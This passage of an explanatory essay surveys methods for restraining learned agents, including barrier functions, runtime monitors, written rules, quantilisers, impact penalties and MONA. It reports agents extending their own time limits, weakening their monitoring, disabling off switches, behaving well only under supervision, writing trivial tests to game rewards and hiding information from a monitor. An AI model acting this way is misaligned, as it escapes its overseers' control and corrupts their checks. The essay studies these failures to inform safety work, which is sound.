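$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Far from the boundary, $h$ may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all. Under mild conditions on smoothness, a controller that always satisfies the inequality keeps $h$ at or above 0 forever. The filter executes the input closest to the one the policy proposed:

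$$u = \arg\min_{u'} \|u' - u^{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u') \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

For the robot at the stairs, let $d$ be its distance from the edge, $v$ its speed towards the edge, and $b$ the strongest braking it can manage. It needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop, so a suitable function is the distance left over:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

If the robot accelerates at rate $a$ (negative for braking), then $\dot h = -v - va/b$. With $\alpha(h) = kh$ for some constant $k$, the condition becomes

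$$a \le b\left(\frac{k\,h}{v} - 1\right).$$

If $b = 0.5$ m/s², $k = 0.5$ per second and the robot is moving at 1 m/s, it needs 1 metre to stop.

| Distance from edge | $h$ | Highest acceleration permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | −0.375 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 | −0.5 m/s² (full braking) |

If the policy proposes to speed up at 1.5 metres, the filter makes the robot brake at 0.375 m/s² instead. If the policy proposes to brake harder than that, the filter changes nothing. The limit never requires more braking than the robot can produce, so $h$ is a valid barrier function.

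The guarantee depends on the value of $b$. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 0.4 m/s², it needs 1.25 metres to stop from 1 m/s, but at $h=0$ it has only 1 metre. Ames and colleagues point out that such a controller tends to bring a system back if noise or a modelling error pushes it slightly outside the safe set. That helps a drone that has drifted into a forbidden zone, but not a robot that is already too close to stop. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under disturbances the guarantee holds for a relaxed version of the safe set, so engineers need to set the boundary some way inside the real limit.

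Somebody also has to find $h$. For braking, it follows from school physics, but it is hard to say what distance to the edge would mean for an agent that edits databases.

### Handing over to a simple controller

Runtime assurance lets the learned controller run until the system approaches danger, then gives control to a simple backup. Engineers verify only the backup and the monitor that triggers the switch, so the learned controller can be arbitrarily large and hard to understand.

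The robot's backup would brake as hard as possible. The monitor must switch to the backup while it can still succeed, allowing for the time until the next check. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.2 seconds and the robot is moving at 1 m/s. In the worst case, the robot accelerates at 0.5 m/s² until the next check, covering 0.21 metres and reaching 1.1 m/s. It then needs 1.21 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch when the edge is less than 1.42 metres away.

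The barrier function starts to restrict this robot much earlier than runtime assurance does. At 1 m/s, it limits acceleration once the robot is less than 5 metres from the edge, and from 3 metres it prevents the robot from speeding up at all. Runtime assurance lets the robot drive freely for longer and then stops it outright. That works well when stopping is safe, but an aircraft's backup controller has to keep the aircraft flying, and a software agent that halts halfway through converting a database may leave the database unusable.

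### Limits on average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning builds the limit into training instead. Designers assign a cost to each violation and look for the policy with the highest reward whose expected cost stays within a budget:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected total reward, $J_c$ the expected total cost and $d$ the budget. If each fall down the stairs has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.001, a policy that falls once in a thousand runs is acceptable. If driving faster earns more reward, training favors policies that use up that allowance.

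This budget limits an average, whereas a shield, a barrier function or a runtime monitor applies to every action. The agent may also exceed the limit during training, before it has learned to stay within it. Even with a budget of zero, violations remain possible, because training can only estimate the expected cost from the runs so far. The method is better suited to harms that are easy to count and tolerable if occasional, such as scuffed skirting boards. It doesn't need a formal rule for each situation or a world model when the agent acts.

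### Harms that pass the filter

A filter with a formal guarantee can still let harm through if its world model is wrong, and optimisation makes this worse because the agent can learn to exploit the model's errors. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that Ha and Schmidhuber trained entirely inside a learned imitation of the video game *Doom*. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the imitation's monsters from shooting or made their fireballs fade as they formed, which would have failed in the real game. An agent that trains behind a filter could similarly learn harmful actions that earn reward, because the filter allows any action whose harm its world model misses. In the Atari experiments with a learned Blocker, the *Road Runner* agent found a fatal position that the Blocker did not recognise.

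The rule may also omit a harm, as everyone's rules did in the tokamak. A better world model would not have helped there, because a verifier whose rule covers only the plasma cannot use even a perfect prediction of the strain on the machine.

Steps that are harmless alone can also be harmful in combination. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a password file and then contacts an outside server, two routine steps that together may be theft. A filter that checks one action at a time will allow both. A shield can block the sequence because its rule can take earlier actions into account, but only if someone has thought to forbid that combination. It is hard to see how anyone would write such a rule for the slow manipulation of university admissions in PreAct-Bench.

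### Learning around an override

An agent that keeps learning may change its behaviour because of the filter. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this depends on the learning algorithm.

Q-learning estimates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right],$$

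where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The best next action counts in full even if a supervisor will always block it, so the agent learns as if the supervisor did not exist. A variant of the Sarsa algorithm, Virtual Sarsa, has the same effect because it uses the next action that the policy proposes. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that is really executed, after any override, so states under supervision look less valuable. Evolution strategies ignore individual steps. They try out whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward.

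Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on a small task with a flaw in its scoring. The agent starts by choosing whether to work in a simulation or for real. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 for real, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 for real. If the agent chooses real work, a supervisor first checks whether its policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation. If so, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

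| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Reward for its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Real work | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Real work | Honest | Exploits | 3 |

Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs. Empirical Sarsa learned to avoid the place where the supervisor intervened. Evolution strategies produced a policy that behaves well in the test and badly afterwards, without needing anything like a wish to deceive. Langlois and Everitt prefer the agents that earned the least reward, because the supervisor can see from those agents' repeated attempts that the reward is flawed.

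Agents that ignore overrides can also ignore a loss of control over their own actions. In another task, the agent could disable a switch that let a supervisor interrupt it. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. In a whisky task, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it because they ignored its effect on their later moves, while the other two avoided it.

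The environments were tiny, and the proof that Q-learning ignores overrides assumes that the agent keeps executing every action in every state. The proof therefore doesn't cover a filter that always blocks an action. Langlois and Everitt also didn't test language models, which developers often train by scoring whole runs. In that respect, the training resembles evolution strategies more than Q-learning, so a language-model agent trained behind a filter may not ignore it. Freezing the agent before adding the filter avoids the problem, as long as nobody later trains the agent on the filtered runs.

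### Permissions, isolation and written rules

Restricting a language-model agent's permissions blocks unsafe actions, as removing the coils did for the tokamak. An agent that summarises reports doesn't need to delete files or send email, so an administrator can withhold both permissions without having to imagine why the agent might try either. Isolation limits the damage from the actions the agent can still take. The agent works on copies in a closed environment, ideally without a network connection, and a person or a separate program decides what leaves that environment.

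Both work only if the agent can't change the limits. Dharna and colleagues describe The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments on its own. Its developers limited each run to two hours, but when one experiment took too long, the system edited the code to extend the limit to four. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical results by writing programs, found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make the task easier. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's own monitoring of them.

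Permissions are also too coarse for many jobs. A coding agent has to delete some files, for example, and a second model could judge which deletions to allow. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) found that agents often carry out actions whose risks they can identify when asked. It therefore uses another copy of the same model to criticise each proposed action, and the agent revises the action until the critic accepts it or the attempts run out. The critic can catch risks that the agent failed to take into account, but not risks that the underlying model can't identify. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code, which also reviews commands before they run, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the company's test.

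Written rules are easier to inspect. Ma and colleagues build them from simple conditions that software can check, such as "deletes a file" or "near a heat source". The rules experts wrote for agents that run programs were too broad, with 31 false alarms and one miss. The experts' rules for simulated household robots were too narrow and missed 35 of 52 unsafe runs.

AutoSpec revises such rules using runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It collects the runs that the current rules get wrong and uses a logic program to find the few conditions that best separate missed harms from false alarms. It then tries edits to the rules and keeps the best. For example, a rule that blocks all deletions might gain an exception for temporary files, and then a second clause to catch a deletion command that the first version missed. The table shows the precision and recall of each filter, counting every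 blocked run as a warning.

| Filter | Programs: precision | Programs: recall | Robots: precision | Robots: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' rules | 0.544 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.327 |
| Language-model classifier | 1.000 | 0.684 | 0.842 | 0.923 |
| AutoSpec | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.942 |
| AutoSpec, new tasks | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.800 | 0.889 |

The last row is the fairest guide to how AutoSpec would perform in practice. The robot figures in the third row seem to include runs that AutoSpec learned from, because they cover all 52 unsafe robot runs in the data set. On new tasks, the two F1 scores were 0.957 and 0.842.

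Even these results may overstate how well the method works. The program runs averaged only 1.4 events, and a language model generated the safe ones under instructions to avoid triggering the security conditions. Still, the method improves greatly on the experts' robot rules and produces a rule that people can read and correct. Ten practitioners rated ease of modification at 4.83 out of 5 for AutoSpec and 2.73 for the language-model classifier.

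The rules still missed about one unsafe program run in twelve and one unsafe robot run in nine. They help prevent everyday damage but are far from setting a bound on risky actions. Ma and colleagues intend them as one layer of defence, alongside others such as isolation and human supervision. AutoSpec also learns from harm that someone has already seen and labelled, so it would have written the tokamak rule only after the experiment in which it was needed.

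### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending the idea of the shield to AI systems in general. Above some level of risk, developers would have to show with a quantitative guarantee that their system is safe, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants must. The guarantee would come from three components: a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The proof can cover a single output, such as a plan or a piece of code, so the system that produced it can remain a black box.

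The proposal has more and less ambitious versions. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5, where level 1 is a learned black-box simulator, level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model formally derived from the laws of physics. They grade specifications from 0 to 7, where level 2 is a rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets, level 3 is a hand-written formal rule for a limited property, and level 7 is a complete encoding of everything people might want.

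The guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy that is provably safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps is only 37%. Raising it to 99% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000.

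The world may be too complex to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues' first reply to this objection is that a model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. But this works only for uncertainty that somebody has thought to include. The tokamak's designers, for example, could have included uncertainty about the coils only if they had suspected that the coils mattered.

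They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But such an AI may have a model that nobody can read or audit. The AI also needs to find only one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to rule out every way the AI could cause harm.

Their strongest reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. Testing relies on the often unstated assumption that use will resemble the tests. Explicit assumptions are easier to criticise, though a proof can also make a poor model seem more trustworthy than it is.

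People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible behaviour and requiring the system to be safe for all of it, as the shield does by allowing for the owner pouring descaler at any moment. A wider range leaves the system fewer permitted actions. Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can't rely on physics alone, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

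Writing the specification is a separate problem. Specifying that a drone must keep away from obstacles is routine, but Dalrymple and colleagues admit that they can't easily say what it would mean for a chatbot never to give harmful advice. Melo and colleagues' plan to build AI systems from provably safe components has the same problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that machine learning would make proofs easier to find, and AI has become much better at mathematics since 2024. Dharna and colleagues note that it has solved some important open problems on its own. This helps the verifier, but it does not supply a true model of the world or a complete list of harms. The filters now used for language-model agents remain low on the scales for both world models and specifications. Those that use another language model to predict an action's consequences have a level 1 world model and usually a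 level 2 specification. AutoSpec's rules are close to a level 3 specification, but they have no world model, because they match patterns in the action the agent is about to take without calculating what would happen next.

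## Training agents to choose more foreseeable actions

A filter can block only the harms its designers have described. Designers can also change what an agent optimises, or how strongly it optimises, so it has less reason to look for unexpected actions. They don't need a list of harms for this, but they do need something else they can trust, such as a record of ordinary behaviour or an overseer's judgement. Most of these methods also reduce the agent's performance.

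### Picking at random from the better ordinary actions

A trading agent that maximises profit may crash the market if its objective doesn't penalise a crash. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a less extreme agent, the quantiliser, in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI had summarised in *New paper* (2015). A quantiliser starts from a base policy that people generally trust, such as one that gives each action the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by its objective, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction $q$ of the base policy's probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its probability. With $q = 1$ it copies the base policy, and as $q$ approaches zero it comes to pick only the best action that the base policy ever takes.

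*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is almost certainly safe, even though nobody has checked the apples. Someone who searches the heap for the best apple by a faulty standard may pick the rotten one.

The quantiliser's limit on harm follows from its definition. Let $D(a)$ be the base policy's probability of action $a$, and $Q(a)$ the quantiliser's. The actions it keeps have a total probability of $q$ under the base policy, so each becomes at most $1/q$ times as likely, and the others never happen. If $c(a) \ge 0$ is the harm that an action does, then

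$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}.$$

Suppose human cleaners mix bleach with descaler once in a million visits, and a robot with $q = 0.01$ uses their behaviour as its base policy. The robot will mix them at most once in 10,000 visits. It reaches that limit only if every such visit scores in the top hundredth on its objective, perhaps because the mixture removes stains well. A robot that maximised the same objective might mix them every time.

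Developers do something similar when they draw several answers from a language model and keep the one with the highest score. The chance that a particular answer appears among $N$ draws is at most $N$ times its probability in a single draw, so keeping the best of 100 makes any answer at most 100 times as likely, the same limit as $q = 0.01$.

The limit is only as good as the base policy. If the cleaners mixed the two liquids once in 50 visits, the bound would be 2, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. A learned copy of the cleaners' behaviour may also overestimate the probability of mixing them, putting it at one in a thousand when the true figure is one in a million. A record of what people do is also a poor guide to what is safe for a robot that is much stronger or faster than they are.

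Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that the guarantee also requires a limit on how much good the base policy's actions can do in ways the objective doesn't measure. Without that limit, the base policy could look safe on average because a few very beneficial actions offset a few very harmful ones. The quantiliser might then keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones.

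Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated games with flawed objectives. In one, the agent controlled a hopping robot and received reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to stay up and travel far. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent leaned forward and fell over. Carey trained the quantilisers to imitate the highest-scoring fraction of 3,835 human runs. They did better on the real aim than the ordinary agent in all three games.

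Imitating all of the human runs was a harder baseline to beat. The quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ clearly beat it in the hopping game, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, a car between two hills and video pinball. The small number of recordings may partly explain the worse results, since the best 1% of 380 pinball games is only about four. Of the three games, the theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball.

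### Why the limit weakens over many steps

Suppose a task has ten steps, and at each step the base policy has a one-in-ten chance of taking an excellent action. A quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ at every step will take ten excellent actions. But each step can multiply the probability of a harmful sequence by ten, so a sequence that the base policy produces once in ten billion runs could happen every time.

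The agent could instead quantilise once, over whole runs, with $q = 0.01$. No harmful run can then become more than 100 times as likely as under the base policy. However, the best 1% of the base policy's runs usually contain only four excellent actions out of ten, so this loses most of the improvement.

Harm can also build up across separate decisions. For example, a human trader may place a huge bet once in a hundred days without endangering the market, but a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ that ranks huge bets highest will place one every day. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Choosing $q$ is another problem. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilisation to agents whose reward may be wrong. It has the designer set the threshold and leaves open when an agent could adjust it itself.

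### Penalties for departing from a reference policy

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The agent then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)},$$

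where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This resembles quantilisation, but it limits the average departure instead of the departure for each action. A quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ has a divergence of at most $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. Another policy with the same divergence could take a one-in-a-million action 38% of the time, whereas the quantiliser could take it at most 0.01% of the time.

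The result also depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose the one-in-a-million action earns a reward of 1 because of a flaw in the objective, and everything else earns 0. The best policy takes that action about 2% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.8% of the time with $\beta = 0.05$. A designer who doesn't know how large the flaw is can't tell whether the agent will take the action rarely or almost always.

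In *Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Maree (2023) regularises agents towards a distribution of actions that the designer has chosen, rather than one copied from earlier behaviour. For investment advice, Maree trained five agents, each with a preference for the types of asset associated with one personality trait, and blended them to suit a customer. The customer can then foresee roughly what kinds of asset the system will buy, but this does not limit the loss from any single purchase.

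### Penalties for changing what is possible

Many serious side effects have something in common: they change what anyone can do afterwards. A robot that breaks a machine can no longer make anything with it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use this in a method called attainable utility preservation. Besides its main reward $R$, the agent has a set of auxiliary goals, and it learns how well it could achieve each of them. It then loses reward for any action that changes those abilities, compared with doing nothing:

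$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could achieve on goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing.

Suppose the cleaning robot has three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing. Knocking over the plant pot makes one of them impossible and leaves the others unchanged. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the penalty is $0.67 \times 10/30$, or about 0.22. The robot will therefore knock over the pot for an extra reward of 0.3, but not for 0.1.

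The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people care about. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five random goals were enough to prevent one of the side effects. Their full method passed all five tests. A standard agent wedged a crate in a corner and bumped into a person, but theirs did neither. Penalising gains in ability as well as losses matters when someone wants to switch the agent off, because an agent that escapes shutdown can achieve more than one that is off.

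An agent using a simpler version of the method still disabled its off switch. This version compared disabling the switch with doing nothing only one step ahead, and an agent that waited one step could still disable the switch on the next. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.996, an auxiliary goal of staying switched on would be worth 250 after disabling the switch and 249 after waiting. The penalty was therefore based on a difference of 1, although the difference between staying on and being switched off was 250. The full method avoided this by simulating both options for several steps, using a perfect model of the grid world.

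Too strong a penalty keeps the agent from finishing its task. Finishing ended the run, which made every auxiliary goal unattainable, so the reward for finishing was $1 - \lambda$. When $\lambda$ was above 1, this reward was negative and the agent never finished.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tests the method in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain patterns. Damage to green cells did not affect the reward and was counted as a side effect. A single auxiliary goal, learned from random exploration, was enough to reduce this damage. The table compares the method with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

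| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO | Reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Building among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The penalty did not always reduce reward, but between a quarter and three quarters of the damage remained. When the researchers set the penalty well above their default, the agent stopped moving. The method also restrains only the agent's final policy, so the agent can still make damaging mistakes during training.

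### An impact penalty for a coding agent

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the idea to language-model agents and applied it when the agent chooses an action, without retraining it. Several weaker models score each possible action and a cautious default. The more an action's scores differ from those of the default, the larger its penalty. The system also adjusts the strength of the penalty as it goes:

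$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\ell_t$ is 1 if the last action was harmful and 0 if not, $\alpha$ is the share of harmful actions that the operator will tolerate, and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, one harmful action raises $\lambda$ by 0.285, and it takes 19 harmless ones to bring it back down. If the default is always harmless and the reviewers always give other actions different scores, the long-run share of harmful actions cannot exceed $\alpha$.

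For the coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, the most thorough patch came from an agent with secret instructions to insert a security flaw. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed the patches, with the least thorough one as the default. The last column of the table shows the result that a lottery between the most and least thorough patches would give if the same share of flawed patches were accepted.

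| Setting | Flawed patches accepted | Problems solved | Solved by a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The system kept close to its targets, but it solved only a few more problems than the lottery would have. The reviewers therefore contributed little in this test. The control came mainly from feedback after each choice on whether the accepted patch was flawed. In real use, a company might not find out whether a patch was flawed for months.

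The reviewers contributed more in a text-based adventure game from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels unethical choices. With a target of 15%, the violation rate fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the average reward was 55.5, compared with 54.0 without the penalty. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. It becomes stricter only after harm happens, which is too late to prevent a risky action.

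### Rewarding steps that an overseer approves

An agent can also do harm through a plan whose steps look acceptable one by one. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans, because a step earns credit for every reward that follows it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. Their method, whose name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", trains the agent to maximise only

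$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's foresight instead of from what worked.

In the simplest of their three experiments, an agent in a grid world should push one box into a hole. The run ends when a camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. Suppose the intended route takes 10 steps and the trick takes 25. The intended route earns 0.90 and the trick earns 1.75, so ordinary training favours the trick. Under MONA, blocking the camera immediately reduces the reward by 0.01 and the overseer sees no use in it, so the agent has no reason to learn it. As the researchers let the agent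 optimise over more future steps, the trick returned.

The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA used the same ratings, but didn't reward the model's choice of tests when its code later passed them. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

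In the third experiment, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model avoided the penalty but still conveyed nationality, by describing an English applicant's finances in a more doubtful tone than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. With MONA, changing the nationality did not change the decisions, and the model scored about as well as possible without that information.

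The approval must not depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the outcome a fixed copy of the model reached by finishing the task, the hidden signals came back. This rules out a convenient way to automate approval, so a person or a trusted model has to judge plans in advance.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. It still has an incentive to make an action look good to the overseer. Designers therefore have to divide the work into steps that the overseer can evaluate accurately. For a cleaning robot, "clean the bathroom" would be too large a step, because the overseer could approve it without knowing which bottles the robot will use.

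### Making behaviour less random

Designers can also reward predictability directly. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, train agents to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] - k\,\bar h,$$

where $\bar h$ is the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next state for someone who knows the current one. It is zero if the same state always leads to the same next state. The constant $k$ sets how much reward the agent should give up for predictability.

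They tested the method on simulated walking robots and other tasks. The table compares the average reward at several values of $k$ with that of ordinary PPO training.

| Robot | $k = 0.05$ | $k = 0.1$ | $k = 0.25$ | $k = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (two legs) | +9% | −28% | −43% | −61% |
| Ant (four legs) | +6% | −13% | −47% | −60% |
| HalfCheetah | −1% | +3% | +10% | −14% |

Rewards varied a lot between runs, so the small differences may be chance. The large losses for the Walker and the Ant are less likely to be. The paper describes the rewards as near-optimal, depending on $k$, but for these two robots that is true only of the weakest setting, which also reduced the entropy rate least.

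On a simulated highway, the predictable agents slowed down and stopped overtaking. With $k = 1$, they earned about 9% less reward per step than PPO agents, but their runs lasted longer, so they earned more in total. At a roundabout, other cars were the main source of uncertainty, so the predictable agents drove fast to leave it sooner. One agent with a strong predictability term earned an average of 18.0, while three others in the comparison earned between 22.5 and 29.3. Its runs were also shorter, probably because it crashed more often.

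An agent that acts less randomly can therefore still be dangerous. Suppose one cleaning robot chooses between two harmless routes by tossing a coin, and another always pours bleach onto descaler, which releases toxic gas. If both collect the same amount of dirt, the second scores higher on the objective because its choices have zero entropy, compared with one bit per visit for the first. The owner can predict the second robot perfectly after seeing it once, but that is too late to prevent the first release of gas.

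An agent can also make the world more predictable by interfering with it. In another of the paper's tasks, the agent had to cross a room with moving obstacles and could switch them off for a penalty of 0.05 in reward. Agents trained for predictability consistently switched them off. This was harmless in a grid world, but a home robot with the same objective would have a reason to restrict the movement of people and pets, for example by shutting a dog out of a room. An impact penalty would discourage such interference, so designers might need to combine the two methods.

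### Motion that reveals its goal

Entropy measures how well a statistical model can predict an agent, which may differ from how well a person can. Roboticists who study how people predict robots distinguish predictable motion from legible motion, a distinction formally introduced by Anca Dragan and colleagues, according to *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026). Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it early.

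The two can conflict. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of a robot arm that reaches for one of two neighbouring targets. A straight reach is efficient and predictable, but for most of its length it could be heading for either target. A reach that curves away from the wrong target is less efficient and more legible. The paper scores legibility as

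$$\text{Legibility} = \frac{\int_0^T P(g^* \mid \xi_{0 \to t})\, f(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\,dt},$$

where $P(g^* \mid \xi_{0 \to t})$ is the probability that an observer gives to the true goal after watching the motion up to time $t$, and $f(t)$ gives more weight to early moments.

Suppose soap and bleach stand side by side, and the cleaning robot reaches for the bleach. An observer judges the robot's goal at four moments, weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1 so that earlier judgments count more. If the robot reaches in a straight line, the observer gives bleach probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, for a weighted average of 0.56. If it reaches in a curve, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, and the average is 0.85. With the curved reach, the robot's owner can tell by the second moment that it is reaching for the bleach, and so has more time to stop it.

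Exaggerated motion wastes time when the robot's goal is already obvious. If the bleach is the only bottle on the shelf, for example, the owner learns nothing new from a curved reach. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier method for ignoring how ambiguous the scene is. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that robots move more predictably as uncertainty increases and use cues that make their next action clear.

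Legible motion can also increase people's trust in a robot and their sense of safety, according to studies cited in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025). People may trust the robot too much, however, because legible motion only helps them tell which of the goals they have in mind the robot is pursuing. It doesn't reveal side effects. An owner who sees the robot reach for the bleach still has to know that there is descaler in the sink to recognize the danger.

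### The cost in useful discoveries

People often build learned agents to find things that people have missed, and a method that excludes unforeseen harm can exclude those discoveries too. A quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ can make an action at most 100 times as likely as it is under the base policy. If the base policy were human play, the quantiliser could have played AlphaGo's move 37, a one-in-10,000 choice for a person, at most 1% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would also have made the move difficult or impossible to learn, because an overseer would have had to recognise its value in advance.

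Such restrictions make more sense where the objective is doubtful and mistakes are hard to undo. In Go, where the objective is exact, either restriction would have weakened play without any benefit. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought could do only limited harm, and advised improving monitoring first. The case for such training is stronger now that an internal OpenAI model has got past the restrictions on its environment, but the published tests of MONA on language models cover only two-step tasks.

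Some ways of making agents' actions more foreseeable reduce performance more than others. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that making agents optimise less strongly would reduce performance too much, because it would restrict all of their planning. It favours training over short horizons, which leaves agents free to optimise fully within each horizon.

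Overseers can also recover some discoveries by taking more time to evaluate actions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers could use prediction markets or whole research projects to decide what to approve during training, and that the agent could explain why an action is a good idea. Go experts understood AlphaGo's move 37 after the game, and an overseer who had studied it could approve similar moves. However, an agent that earns approval by explaining itself may learn to argue persuasively for bad actions.
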